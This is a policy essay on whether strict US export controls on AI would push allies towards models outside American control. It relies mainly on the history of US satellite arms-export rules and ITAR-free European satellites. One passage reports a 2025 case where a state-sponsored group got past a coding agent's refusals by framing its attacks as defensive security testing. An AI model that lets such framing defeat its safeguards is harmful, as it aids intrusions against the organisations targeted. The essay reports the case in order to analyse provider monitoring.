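# Would strict US export controls on AI push allies towards models outside American control?

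## Export controls, US-hosted models and the leverage they give

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the start of AI export controls to October 2022, when the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips bound for China. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to govern access to an AI model.

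Few countries have their own frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The United States and China hold about ninety per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Companies and ministries in allied countries therefore mostly use American models over a network, while the models stay on servers that US companies control. This gives those companies, and through them Washington, some say in how people abroad use the technology. The dependence becomes safety leverage when it is used to obtain safer use or development of AI.

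The worry is that strict controls would use up this leverage. An ally that loses access to US-hosted models, or expects to, may buy or build something else, and Washington cannot set conditions on a model it has no part in supplying. The usual precedent is the satellite industry. From 1999 to 2014 the United States regulated commercial satellites as weapons, and a European manufacturer sold one that it advertised as free of US-controlled parts. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, lists the episode among the arguments against tight AI controls, but claims only that the satellite rules "may have fueled the growth of rival space industries". The comparison is attractive because the satellite case combined American dominance, friendly customers, a strict rule and a product built to escape it, but a satellite is assembled from parts and sold once, while a hosted model is not assembled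 in that way and stays with its provider.

### How the controls work

Two departments run most of the US export control system. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to goods, software and technology with civilian uses, including those that also have military uses. The State Department applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to items on the US Munitions List. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains how the two sets of rules differ. Nearly everything of US origin falls under the EAR, but whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Under ITAR, it depends on the item itself, and nearly every listed item needs a licence. Exports to Canada have a limited exemption,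 and treaties exempt certain articles for approved users in Britain and Australia. Exports to most other allies have to wait for State Department approval.

Getting an export license could take months. Agencies reviewing a Commerce Department application have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and they must resolve any dispute within 90 days of the application's registration, unless it goes to the president. The State Department had no general deadline for license applications until January 2008, when a presidential directive set one of 60 days, with exceptions.

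US controls also apply after goods have been exported. Shipping a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and it may need a new licence. Under the EAR, a foreign-made product is generally exempt if controlled US content makes up 25 per cent or less of its value (10 per cent for the most heavily restricted destinations). ITAR has no such allowance. Suppose a European firm builds a $100 million machine containing $20 million of EAR-controlled American parts. The firm can sell it to most of the world without US approval. If the machine also contains one ITAR-controlled valve worth $500, the firm needs State Department approval even to move it from one NATO country to another. The firm therefore has a strong incentive, almost regardless of the valve's price, to design it out, that is, to replace the US component so that the US rules no longer apply.

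This way around the controls is narrower for AI hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes "foreign-direct product" rules, which cover some items made abroad with no American parts because the factory relied on specified US technology or software. When Commerce rewrote its chip controls in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign-direct product rule for advanced computing chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An ally could remove every American component from a data centre and still need a US licence to move some of the remaining chips.

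Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Commerce Department reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licence applications in 2019, about 4 per cent of all the licence applications it received. About 44 per cent of the 1,320 concerned Chinese nationals. At an AI company, the people most affected would be foreign researchers who handle the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the working model. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the staff needed to fix whatever had alarmed the government.

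Exporters can normally read the rules in advance, but the Commerce Department can also use a confidential "is-informed" letter to notify a specific company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement applies at once, with no published rule or comment period. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic. An allied government can plan around a published list of controlled items, but not around a confidential letter to a supplier.

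The export control system already makes some provision for substitution. Since 1969 Congress has directed officials to consider "foreign availability", meaning whether buyers can get a comparable product from a non-US source in quantities large enough to make the control pointless. The test covers rival products that already exist, but not those that the control itself may help create, which is the risk the satellite precedent illustrates.

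### What a host can do that a publisher cannot

Customers of a hosted model send prompts and receive replies, but the weights never leave the provider's servers. Because every request passes through its machines, the provider can check who customers are before opening accounts, log what they do, refuse particular requests, tighten safeguards for all users at once, and stop serving anyone it chooses. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with selling a fighter aircraft, which is largely fixed once delivered.

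An espionage case from September 2025 illustrates the value of a provider being able to monitor how its model is used. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored got around the refusals of the company's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The group then used the agent for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded, but Anthropic detected the campaign. No provider could have done so if the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines.

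The publisher of an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone may download, gives up these powers on release. It can attach licence terms and train the model beforehand to refuse dangerous requests. After release, anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model independently, and fixes in later versions do not change copies already downloaded. US law offers little help, since the EAR generally does not cover software that its maker has released to the public without restriction on further distribution.

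Hosting also leaves gaps in control. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* explains that a provider can block a country far more easily than a nationality, because a provider with hundreds of millions of users does not know their citizenship. That is why Anthropic responded to an order about foreign nationals by switching off both models for everybody. A customer can also use access to build a partial substitute through "distillation", which means sending a model an enormous number of questions and training a second model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly said that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have done this to its models.

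Washington's legal power to direct all this is also unsettled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt "releases" any technology, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce said in 2016 that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. In January 2026 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to foreign remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law fell short. Under a narrower theory, particular outputs count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item such as a cyberweapon. That theory would more readily justify filtering those outputs than banning all foreign access.

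The provider thus has more control over its foreign users than the government has over the provider. This difference may not matter much in practice. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, without a formal prohibition.

### Weights and chips sent abroad

The United States keeps less leverage when it exports AI in forms other than hosted access. A US developer might place a model's weights in a data centre in a partner country, under a licence that requires guards, audits and incident reports. Those terms hold as long as the weights stay in the data centre. Winter-Levy reports the fear that a host government with physical access could copy the weights, or seize the building if it thought a breakthrough was near. One stolen copy would leave the developer in much the same position as if it had published the weights openly. Since November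 2026 the Commerce list has also had no classification for model weights, so a control on them would probably have to take some other form, such as another letter.

A company that sells chips cannot see which models run on them. A licence can name the buyer and the site, but the buyer decides what to run. It has also been hard to control who uses the chips. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still use them remotely. Under a rule that the Commerce Department issued that month, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule does not let Washington see the prompts that those companies send to models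 running on the chips.

After a chip sale, the remaining US leverage comes mostly from the ability to withhold future shipments or the renewal of software keys, which the EAR treats like the products they unlock. This leverage can be strong, but it is limited to supply. An allied data centre full of American chips could run an open-weight model for years without any American company being able to see the requests.

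### Control, diffusion or leverage

When Winter-Levy interviewed companies, officials and analysts in late 2024, they already disagreed about how much of this to share and with whom. He sorted their views into three strategies. He calls these groupings crude, and some people hold one view about chips and another about software.

Advocates of *control* would keep the most advanced chips, large computing clusters and model weights within a small club of countries. They tend to expect dramatic advances within a few years, so they think even a short lead justifies large sacrifices. They also argue that having more countries at the frontier would intensify the race and leave less room for safety testing. Most of the allies in question would be members of this club. Winter-Levy lists Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as certain members, and Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea as probable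 ones. Countries such as India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates would be outside it. An order against all foreign nationals is much stricter than anything these advocates were asking for.

Those who favour *diffusion* want American technology in as many foreign markets as possible before rivals arrive, because customers who have settled on one supplier find it costly to switch. They cite the satellites, along with Britain's attempt during the Industrial Revolution to keep its textile machinery at home. They usually expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, so they see a lead of a year or two as poor compensation for a lost market. They also argue that if Washington will not allow data centres abroad, China may in time offer local ones, and a government may prefer those to a remote American service even if nobody ever threatens to cut that service off.

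*Leverage* is the middle course, in which Washington grants access in return for something. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed conditions confined to safety and security, such as incident reports, protection of model weights against theft, identity checks on data-centre customers and registries of advanced chips. Others would trade access for military basing or votes at the United Nations. Practice seems to have moved towards the broader version. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* reports that the controls were increasingly used as a foreign-policy tool in 2025 and early 2026. Leverage depends on the other side's alternatives, and if Washington misjudges them it may ask for too little in return or demand so much that the customer leaves. Bargaining also takes time, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing had pointed to the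 delays over one Microsoft deal as proof that the Americans were unreliable.

### The claim in five links

The argument that strict controls defeat themselves belongs mainly to the diffusion camp, but it is the leverage camp that has most to lose if it is right. It runs through five links:

1. US controls cut off allies' access to American models, or credibly threaten to.
2. Allies respond by substitution: they move to another supplier or build their own.
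3. The substitute lies outside US control.
4. The United States loses safety leverage as a result.
5. Lifting the controls later does not bring it back.

Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. Washington may exempt its allies, in which case the first step never happens. An ally that resents being cut off may still stay, either to bargain for guarantees or because it lacks the means to leave. Chicago Policy Review doubts that Europe has the unified capital market, cheap energy or large cloud companies to keep paying for new generations of frontier models. Cause is also hard to establish. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "coercion invites exit" and interpret the scramble for other suppliers after June 2026 as an example, but a government that already wanted a national AI industry would have announced one even without the controls.

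Whether the third link holds depends on the layer of the model stack, which consists of the model and the chips, data centres and software it needs. An ally can replace an American model but keep using American chips. Washington would then lose the usage logs and refusals that come with US-hosted models, but could still block the next order of chips. On the fourth link, losing leverage matters only to the extent that someone was using it for safety, or would have. If the fifth link fails because customers return once the rules relax, strict controls reduce US influence for only some years.

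An AI stack is outside US control when no American company or authority can monitor it, alter it or switch it off, though its own country may still regulate it closely. If a French company hosts a French model in France, it can verify customers, keep logs, refuse requests and switch the model off just as an American host can, under whatever rules apply there. An open-weight model on a private server has no such host in any country. Governments can still examine such a model. In July 2026 the British and American AI testing institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but neither institute can repair the copies that people download.

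## Satellites under arms-export rules and Europe's satellite without US parts

The satellite episode began as a dispute about China. Until 1992 the State Department licensed every export of an American communications satellite as a munition. That year it transferred ordinary models to the Commerce Department but kept those with sensitive military features. In 1996 the Clinton administration transferred those to Commerce too, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office. Supporters of the original change argued that no other country treated such satellites as military exports. The State Department still licensed detailed technical discussions about launches.

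Those discussions were riskier than the hardware. American manufacturers often launched satellites on Chinese, Russian or Ukrainian rockets, but nobody takes a satellite apart once it is in orbit. Space launchers and ballistic missiles, however, have much the same engines, propellants and staging, so advice on launchers can improve missiles.

### The crash at Xichang and the law that followed

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite made by the American company Space Systems/Loral, tilted at liftoff, flew into a hillside village near Xichang and exploded. The explosion killed or injured more than a hundred villagers, according to *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, a study of the affair. Long March failures in 1992 and 1995 had already destroyed satellites from Hughes, another American company.

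The insurance broker would not cover further launches until the Chinese launch company explained the failure. The launch company therefore set up a review committee and invited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Intelsat, along with some European and retired American experts. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a sceptical history of the episode, points out that it invited no US officials. GAO concluded that such investigations had given China information that could improve its ballistic missiles. The US government later fined Loral and Hughes heavily for giving this help without a licence.

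The House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox to investigate this and other transfers of technology to China. In October 1998, before the Cox report came out in 1999, Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to return all commercial satellites, with their components and technical data, to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. The administration opposed the change, and the State Department did not want responsibility for them.

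The 1996 transfer came after the events at Xichang, although many in Congress blamed it for them. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, told senators in June 2000 that every case under investigation predated the transfer, in testimony the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed in *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls* (2001). Hoffner puts the crash after the transfer, which seems to be a mistake. But Commerce bore some responsibility. It had shared the licensing since 1992, and between 1994 and 1997 it approved eight foreign launches without requiring Pentagon monitors, and neither State nor Defense objected.

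Congress also adopted a narrower remedy in a separate provision, under which the Pentagon set up a permanent team of monitors to sit in on technical meetings with the Chinese and Russians. The team had 33 people by mid-2000. James Bodner of the Defense Department told the senators that it would stay in place whichever department issued the licences. His evidence suggests that much of the protection against another Xichang did not depend on treating satellites as weapons, though he did not ask Congress to move the licensing back.

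### How a rule about China reached allies

Because the Munitions List covered parts as well as whole satellites, European manufacturers that bought American components had to comply with ITAR too. Reinsch gave the senators the example of DaimlerChrysler Aerospace, which was building satellites in Germany. The company needed State Department approval to sell a satellite containing a piece of American plastic film that was on the list, but if it bought the film from a British firm, it needed no further licence from Britain, which regarded neither the film nor the satellite as a munition. A trade-magazine column, Via Satellite's *The ITAR Handicap* (2004), complained that simple magnets, connectors and ball bearings were under the same controls, although buyers could get them almost anywhere.

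For a single sale, an American company could also need one licence to share technical data, another to make a bid and a third to export the hardware. Sales above $50 million went to Congress as well. Companies also needed a licence to describe a satellite to foreign insurers. Because European companies provided over 70 per cent of launch insurance, even an American satellite launched on an American rocket for an American customer needed State Department approval. When the Commerce Department handled licensing, much of the routine business with Japan and the NATO countries had required no individual licence.

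The State Department worked faster than the industry had predicted. Satellite licences that other departments had to review took an average of 70 working days in the first six months and 50 over the next eight months. Licences that State could decide alone took 17 or 18. John Holum, the department's senior arms control adviser, admitted that these averages were little comfort to component makers who had previously needed no licence for a plant visit or an acceptance test. Meanwhile, the time needed to build a satellite was falling from two or three years to about one. If a manufacturer needed three reviewed licences, one after another, at 50 working days each, the paperwork would take about seven months of a twelve-month job. Clayton Mowry of the Satellite Industry Association told the hearing that the Canadian government had waited ten months for a US licence and then bought a European satellite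 platform instead.

Holum thought the delays might also have given some European companies an excuse for the shorter deadlines they had begun to set for American bids, particularly where another European firm could supply the item.

Washington eased the rule for allies fairly soon. From July 2000, an American supplier could get a single four-year licence for many shipments to approved companies in NATO countries and eight other allies, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. The licence did not cover sales to friendly countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, or any deal that at some stage involved non-allied territory, such as a launch site in Russia or China.

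That exclusion helps to explain why European suppliers were still complaining years later. The French company Sodern makes star trackers, instruments that use the positions of the stars to work out which way a satellite is pointing. In 2005 its managers told the trade paper SpaceNews that they could no longer buy American processors in bulk for stock, because they had to know the final customer and the launch provider before ordering. Satellite manufacturers usually chose suppliers like Sodern only after winning a contract, and then penalised them for late delivery.

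### The orders said to have moved to Europe

*The effects of export control on the space industry*, published in The Space Review in 2006, named Arabsat, Intelsat and the Canadian operator Telesat as customers outside China that had supposedly turned to Astrium, a European manufacturer, because of ITAR. The evidence that ITAR was the reason is good in one case and poor in the other two.

Arabsat is a good example because the trade press reported a reason for its choice at the time, though without a statement from the company. In October 2003, Arabsat ordered two satellites from Astrium. *EADS, ILS win Arabsat contracts* (2003) cites a Space News report from the same week that Astrium and Lockheed Martin were closely matched, but that Arabsat would probably choose Astrium because of export-control concerns. The move was not permanent, since Lockheed Martin (2015) announced in April 2015 that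 Arabsat and a Saudi research agency had ordered two satellites from it.

According to The Space Review, Telesat gave the Anik F1R order to Astrium in 2003 because it was tired of red tape. But *Astrium wins satellite order* (2003) and Aviation Week's *Anik Replacement* both reported that Telesat was replacing Anik F1, a Boeing satellite that was losing power because of a solar-panel fault. That fault gave Telesat an obvious reason to try another manufacturer. When Telesat ordered a second satellite from Astrium in 2004, its president spoke to SpaceDaily about quality and reliability. His remark is weak evidence, since he was unlikely to criticise the State Department on that occasion. Still, Telesat had ordered Anik F2 from Boeing in 2000, well after satellites returned to the Munitions List.

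Intelsat is the weakest of the three. It signed its contract with Astrium on 2 February 2000, as Intelsat's *Amendment No. 4 to Contract INTEL-2400* (2003) records, and cancelled one of the two satellites in 2002. But Via Satellite's *European Satellite Builders Beat US Rivals* (2001) shows that Intelsat also ordered two satellites from Loral in that period. The Loral pair cost an estimated $240 million and the Astrium pair $280 million. Intelsat would hardly have given almost half of this business to Loral, a company at the centre of the China affair, if it had been anxious to avoid US export rules.

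The same list suggests that European manufacturers had other advantages. The American operator GE Americom ordered at least six satellites from the French company Alcatel. Alcatel and Astrium were bringing out larger models, and the strong dollar made American prices less attractive. Boeing was still selling satellites to the European operators Eutelsat and SES, and American manufacturers also won orders from Japan and Malaysia. Mowry, whose job was to lobby against the rule, wrote in *Common Ground* that it might be impossible to say how much of the fall in American market share was due to export controls.

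Some orders may have gone to Europe without US companies bidding for them. Executives told The Space Review that US companies had stayed out of perhaps three to six competitions outside China because they expected trouble with licences. One was for Koreasat 5, a satellite with military and civil uses.

Even the Arabsat order left the customer subject to US export controls, because Astrium used American parts. Astrium's chief executive told SpaceNews in 2013 that the company had kept buying major subsystems from US suppliers despite ITAR. In 2014, after Astrium had become part of Airbus, SpaceNews reported that the company still needed US paperwork before it could send the Astra 2G satellite to the Russian-run launch site at Baikonur. Astrium's customers avoided some of the licences they would have needed with an American manufacturer, but the US government could still delay their launches.

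### The ITAR-free Spacebus 4000

The United States would not license any Munitions List items for China, and the ban also covered satellites launched from China for customers elsewhere. All commercial satellites then contained some American components, so the ban was an effective way to keep Western satellites off Chinese rockets, according to Connectivity Business News.

A satellite with no controlled parts would avoid the ban, and Alcatel Space set out to build one. The company had a policy of offering "ITAR-free" satellites from 2002, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. The label means a product is said to contain nothing controlled under ITAR. Press reports often took it to mean no American parts, but an ITAR-free satellite could contain American parts that US law classed as commercial. This difference later caused the company a great deal of trouble.

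The ITAR-free satellite was a variant of the Spacebus 4000, a platform that Alcatel also sold with American parts. One Spacebus 4000, AMC-12, was launched in February 2005 for an American subsidiary of SES, with a Sodern star tracker that had an American processor. Another, Apstar 6, was launched on a Long March rocket on 12 April for the Hong Kong operator APT. Its star tracker had the same design, but Sodern had made it without US components. Sodern's chief executive expected to phase out the American-equipped version because the company sold too few star trackers to justify making two kinds. American suppliers therefore stood to lose sales even for satellites that had nothing to do with China.

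Alcatel and the Italian group Finmeccanica combined their satellite businesses in 2005 as Alcatel Alenia Space. Thales took Alcatel's place in 2007 with a 67 per cent stake, and the company became Thales Alenia Space. Hoffner dates the Thales takeover to 2005, but the State Department's *Blue Lantern Post-Shipment End Use Check on Satellite Components* (2008) gives 2007, and a December 2005 news item, *Alcatel wins Chinese satellite contract*, still uses the name Alcatel Alenia Space.

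Public money for replacement parts came too late to help Apstar 6 much. The European Space Agency (ESA) started its European Components Initiative with the French and German space agencies in 2004. Nikulainen and Marchand (2011), in *European Components Initiative*, describe the first aim as "pin to pin" replacements for ITAR-controlled American devices, parts that would fit in the same place without a redesign of the circuit. These parts included power transistors, fuses, relays and microwave chips. The first phase produced about 20 components with ESA money and 11 more with French and German money, according to ESA's *European Component Initiative (ECI)*. An ESA official told SpaceNews in 2013 that a component commonly takes ten years from first investment to flight readiness. Alcatel must therefore have built its first ITAR-free satellites largely from parts already on sale, some of which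 were American.

By February 2012 the company had sold eight of these satellites, and China had launched five of them, according to Reuters' *US squeezes French-led satellite maker over China*. The main customers were Chinese and Hong Kong operators, whose orders included Apstar 6, Chinasat 6B, Chinasat 9 and Apstar 7 (SatNews, 2009). Apstar 7 is the clearest example of the company displacing an American supplier, because it replaced a satellite that Loral had delivered to China before the rules changed (SpaceNews). But the French company did not owe all its Chinese business to ITAR, as it had been cultivating that market for more than twenty years.

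Other buyers wanted a cheap launch. Company officials said in 2007 that avoiding ITAR added about 6 per cent to the cost of a satellite, but that the low price of a Chinese rocket generally more than made up for it (Choi, 2007, *China Launches New Communications Satellite*). On a €128.5 million contract like Apstar 7's, the extra cost would be around €7 million. The French operator Eutelsat launched an ITAR-free satellite on a Chinese Long March rocket in October 2011, according to Connectivity Business News. The government of Turkmenistan ordered an ITAR-free satellite the same year. Eutelsat could still buy American satellites, but chose an ITAR-free one so that it could use the Chinese rocket.

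### What the State Department found

In May 2008 the State Department asked its embassy in Paris to check whether the label was true. It had searched its own records and found 56 approvals since 1999 that mentioned Spacebus. Those from June to December 2007 included 7,500 transistors for power control units in future Spacebus 4000 satellites for unnamed customers. The approvals were a reason to ask for the parts lists, but they did not prove that any such parts had reached China, since the company sold the same platform elsewhere with American parts. Power transistors were also among the devices that ESA was paying European firms to replace.

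Thales Alenia Space said it had accounted for all the ITAR-controlled items it had bought and none had gone into the satellites for China. The department then asked for detailed designs and a list of every component, whatever its origin. The company refused, saying that the data were proprietary and that French law forbade it to hand them over, according to a 2012 SpaceNews editorial fairly sympathetic to the company. In December 2011 three senior House Republicans had pressed Secretary of State Hillary Clinton to act. On 24 January 2012 the department warned the company that it might refuse export licences to its American suppliers unless it produced the information within 30 days.

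The warning was serious because the company sold much more than ITAR-free satellites. It had sales of about €2 billion in 2010, and Reuters reported that licence refusals could disrupt its civil and military business worldwide. Washington had lost control over the ITAR-free satellites, but it could still put pressure on the manufacturer through the rest of its business.

The two sides settled the matter in August 2013. Thales Alenia Space announced that it had stopped calling some of its satellites "unrestricted". In a statement that SpaceNews printed in full, the company said US suppliers had been misclassifying controlled parts as commercial since about 2000. The State Department had concluded that any violations were the suppliers', not the company's.

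One of those suppliers was Aeroflex, a maker of radiation-hardened electronics in New York State. Between 2001 and 2003 it shipped 100 chips to France that were customised for the Spacebus 4000 and were later launched from China. SpaceNews reported that the State Department accused Aeroflex of 158 violations, some involving Indian satellites. The State Department (2013) announced a settlement under which, according to SpaceNews, Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million fine, half of it suspended. Aeroflex had reported most of the violations itself, including the Spacebus shipments, and had relied on Commerce Department guidance to classify its products.

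By then Thales Alenia Space had already abandoned its ITAR-free line and had given two different explanations. Earlier in 2013 its officials said the State Department kept adding trivial parts to the Munitions List to block sales to China. ESA officials said much the same, and Astrium's technology chief complained in SpaceNews' *But Some Components Will Continue To Be Imported* that parts had moved onto the list without their characteristics changing. In August Thales Alenia Space blamed its suppliers instead. The company had good reason to accept an account that cleared it and kept its American parts coming, so the August statement does not show that the earlier complaint was baseless. The case against Aeroflex is firmer, because the State Department had told Aeroflex that one of its satellite chips was ITAR-controlled and Aeroflex had failed to apply that ruling to similar chips.

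Hoffner concludes that the Spacebus 4000 had never been ITAR-free. The company's statement did not address the eight satellites individually, so "never" may be slightly too strong, but the label was certainly unreliable. This made little practical difference to the Chinese operators, whose satellites were already in orbit by 2013, when the parts were found to have needed licences.

### How far it was a substitute

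Thales Alenia Space never tried to make all its satellites ITAR-free, and its officials said in 2007 that they had no intention of doing so. A complete switch would have lowered the unit cost, but the suppliers of non-American parts could not have increased their output quickly enough to meet demand. Other European manufacturers were slower still, and some described being ITAR-free as a minor competitive advantage, according to SpaceNews. The German company OHB planned an ITAR-free satellite under its Small GEO programme, which nine European governments funded with €190 million. The first satellite was to have American parts, with an ITAR-free version available later at a slightly higher price, SpaceNews reported.

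The American ban may even have helped Arianespace, the European launch company. ESA's director of launchers called it a paradox that ITAR had protected the company, which presumably won business that would otherwise have gone to China.

Europe reduced its dependence on American satellite parts, but slowly. The industry association Eurospace estimated that American products made up 75 per cent of the electronics in an average European satellite in 2006 and 60 per cent by early 2013. Japanese suppliers gained about a third of the share that American suppliers lost. According to ESA, the use of European components had been falling for a decade until 2006, so Europe does not seem to have moved away from American parts in the years just after 1999. Even ESA's target for 2020 left the American share at 45 per cent.

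Avoiding a US veto was only one reason for the effort. ESA's head of quality, Jack Bosma, complained that ITAR barred his staff from opening or examining American components. When a part failed in orbit, they could not find out why. An ally could therefore have a practical reason to replace an American supplier even if it expected to get every licence it asked for.

The component programme has also outlasted the ITAR-free satellite. By 2013 small European companies had product lines that depended on it, and SpaceNews judged that governments would find the programme difficult to reverse. ESA still promotes its components programme as a source of parts "free from export restrictions". In January 2026 French space minister Philippe Baptiste called for "ITAR-free constellations" with no American kill switch, according to ARY News' *EU should only buy European components for defence, France space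 minister says*.

The record therefore gives only limited support to the idea that strict controls drive allies away. Where the rule caused delays, a few customers may have changed manufacturer, but the new manufacturer still used American parts. Only the outright ban on China led to a satellite designed to escape US law, and even that one contained controlled American chips. An ally that loses all access to a US-hosted AI model resembles the Chinese operators more than Arabsat or Telesat, so the mild reaction of most satellite customers may be a poor guide to how that ally would react.

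Thales Alenia Space kept its American suppliers. At a space conference in Colorado Springs in April 2026, it described US export rules as a risk it had learned to manage, de Selding reported in *Thales Alenia Space*. The company was still spending more than $100 million a year in the United States and did not expect to reduce its American content in the near term. That spending was at least seven times the annual amount ESA was spending on replacement components in 2013.

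## What the economic studies of the satellite rules measured

The orders from Arabsat, Telesat and Intelsat are too few to show what the 1999 rule cost American satellite manufacturers as a whole. Between 2006 and 2014, a space magazine, two government teams and an industry association each tried to estimate that cost. They looked at American companies' lost sales and the American share of the world market. Spread evenly over the years they cover, their estimates of lost sales range from about $250 million to $1.9 billion a year.

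### The estimates of lost sales

The Space Review multiplied a count of satellite contracts by a price per satellite. Between the rule taking effect and 2006, Chinese operators ordered slightly more than six satellites from European and Israeli manufacturers. The magazine valued these orders at $1.5 billion to $3.0 billion. It also counted three to six competitions elsewhere that American companies had reportedly stayed out of, which brought the total to between $2.5 billion and $6.0 billion.

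The estimate of nine to twelve lost satellites is plausible, but the implied price of roughly $250 million to $500 million each looks too high. The magazine's figure for an average satellite seems to include launch and insurance, and most of that money would not have gone to the manufacturer. Intelsat's orders from Loral and Astrium cost $120 million to $140 million a satellite. At $130 million each, the lost satellites would come to between $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion, well below the bottom of the published range.

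The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) relied on a questionnaire that the Commerce Department sent to 274 space companies and business units that February. The law obliged them to answer, and 202 did. The respondents estimated that they had lost $2.35 billion in sales to ITAR licensing from 2003 to 2006, an average of $588 million a year. Losses were highest in 2003, at $712 million. The total was about 1 per cent of the companies' revenue, but Hoffner calculates that it was 17 per cent of their foreign sales.

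Refusals explain little of this. The State Department turned down 67 of the companies' applications in four years, about 1 per cent, and only around a quarter of those were for Europe, Japan or Canada. The companies mainly blamed delay. The average wait for a technical assistance agreement, the licence for discussing technical details with a foreign customer, rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

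The same companies reported losing less than $1 million to EAR licensing over the four years, on about $210 million of licensed sales. This matters for AI because the controls on chips and models come under the EAR. But the small loss doesn't show that EAR controls are harmless. Satellites and their parts were all under ITAR at the time, so the space products left under the EAR were probably ones that few governments worried about.

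The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, gave a much higher figure. In a statement carried by Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012), it estimated that manufacturers had lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, along with about 9,000 direct jobs a year. The lost revenue averages $1.9 billion a year, more than three times what the companies had reported to the government. One way to reach a figure of this size is to blame the rules for the whole fall in the American share of world revenue. If American manufacturers had kept the 63 per cent they held in 1996–1998, they would have earned about $14 billion more between 1999 and 2006, or $1.8 billion a year. If the association reasoned this way, it assumed that the rules had caused the losses, which is what its estimate was meant to show.

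The last and largest survey was for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). Between June 2012 and April 2013, 3,780 companies, universities and other organisations completed its questionnaire. Of these, 995 had exported space products or services under ITAR or the EAR in 2009–2012, and 35 per cent of those exporters said they had lost sales to foreign competitors because of the controls. They reported the lost sales by ticking ranges of dollar amounts, and the bureau added up the lower ends of the ranges to get $988 million and the upper ends to get $2 billion.

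Losses in the later survey came to $250 million to $500 million a year, less than companies had reported in 2007, even though the later survey had almost nineteen times as many respondents and satellites were still under ITAR. The losses were also concentrated, with two organisations reporting more than $100 million each, together at least a fifth of the lower total, while 226 reported less than $2 million each. If the rule had driven away more and more customers, the later figure would probably be higher. However, a company that had given up exporting by 2009 would have had few lost sales to report.

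### Asking companies why they lost

The 2014 survey also asked about particular kinds of harm. According to the counts that Hoffner reproduces, 257 respondents (about 7 per cent of the total) said that US controls had led foreign organisations to design out American products or avoid buying them, and 223 (about 6 per cent) said that the controls had encouraged foreign rivals to offer ITAR-free products. The percentages printed beside the counts, 22.5 and 19.7, appear to be shares of the 995 exporters.

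The most common complaint, made by 336 respondents, was that they had avoided exporting products subject to ITAR. One large company turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian firm that made satellite products. The customer said the parts were not controlled, but the company found the rules hard to decipher and decided not to risk it. In such cases, the ally had to find another supplier because the American company would not sell.

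Other answers fit the usual account better. One small company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that customers in allied countries would do everything possible to avoid ITAR, and said "we are the supplier of last choice". Another 128 respondents said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors.

A company knows that it lost an order but often has to guess why. A buyer that prefers a cheaper European satellite may cite US paperwork to be polite, and a sales manager would probably rather blame the State Department than the price. The companies also wanted the rule changed and knew that the government would read their answers. If a satellite manufacturer and its parts supplier both reported the same lost contract, the survey total would include part of its value twice.

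The wording of the question also made a difference. In the 2007 survey, export controls made up 58 per cent of companies' answers about their main barriers in foreign markets, and cost made up only 5 per cent. When asked what made particular foreign products competitive, companies named cost for 37 per cent of the products. The prime contractors thought export controls affected only 23 per cent of theirs. Most people would perhaps not call cost a barrier, but the 58 per cent does not measure how many sales the rules prevented.

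The results may also have depended on who ran the survey. SpaceNews reported that more than 70 per cent of respondents to the Aerospace Industries Association's survey had lost sales because of export controls, twice the rate among exporters in the government's survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security was not quite neutral either. It was due to take over licensing most commercial satellites under the reform that its report discussed, and all eight possible effects on its list were harms.

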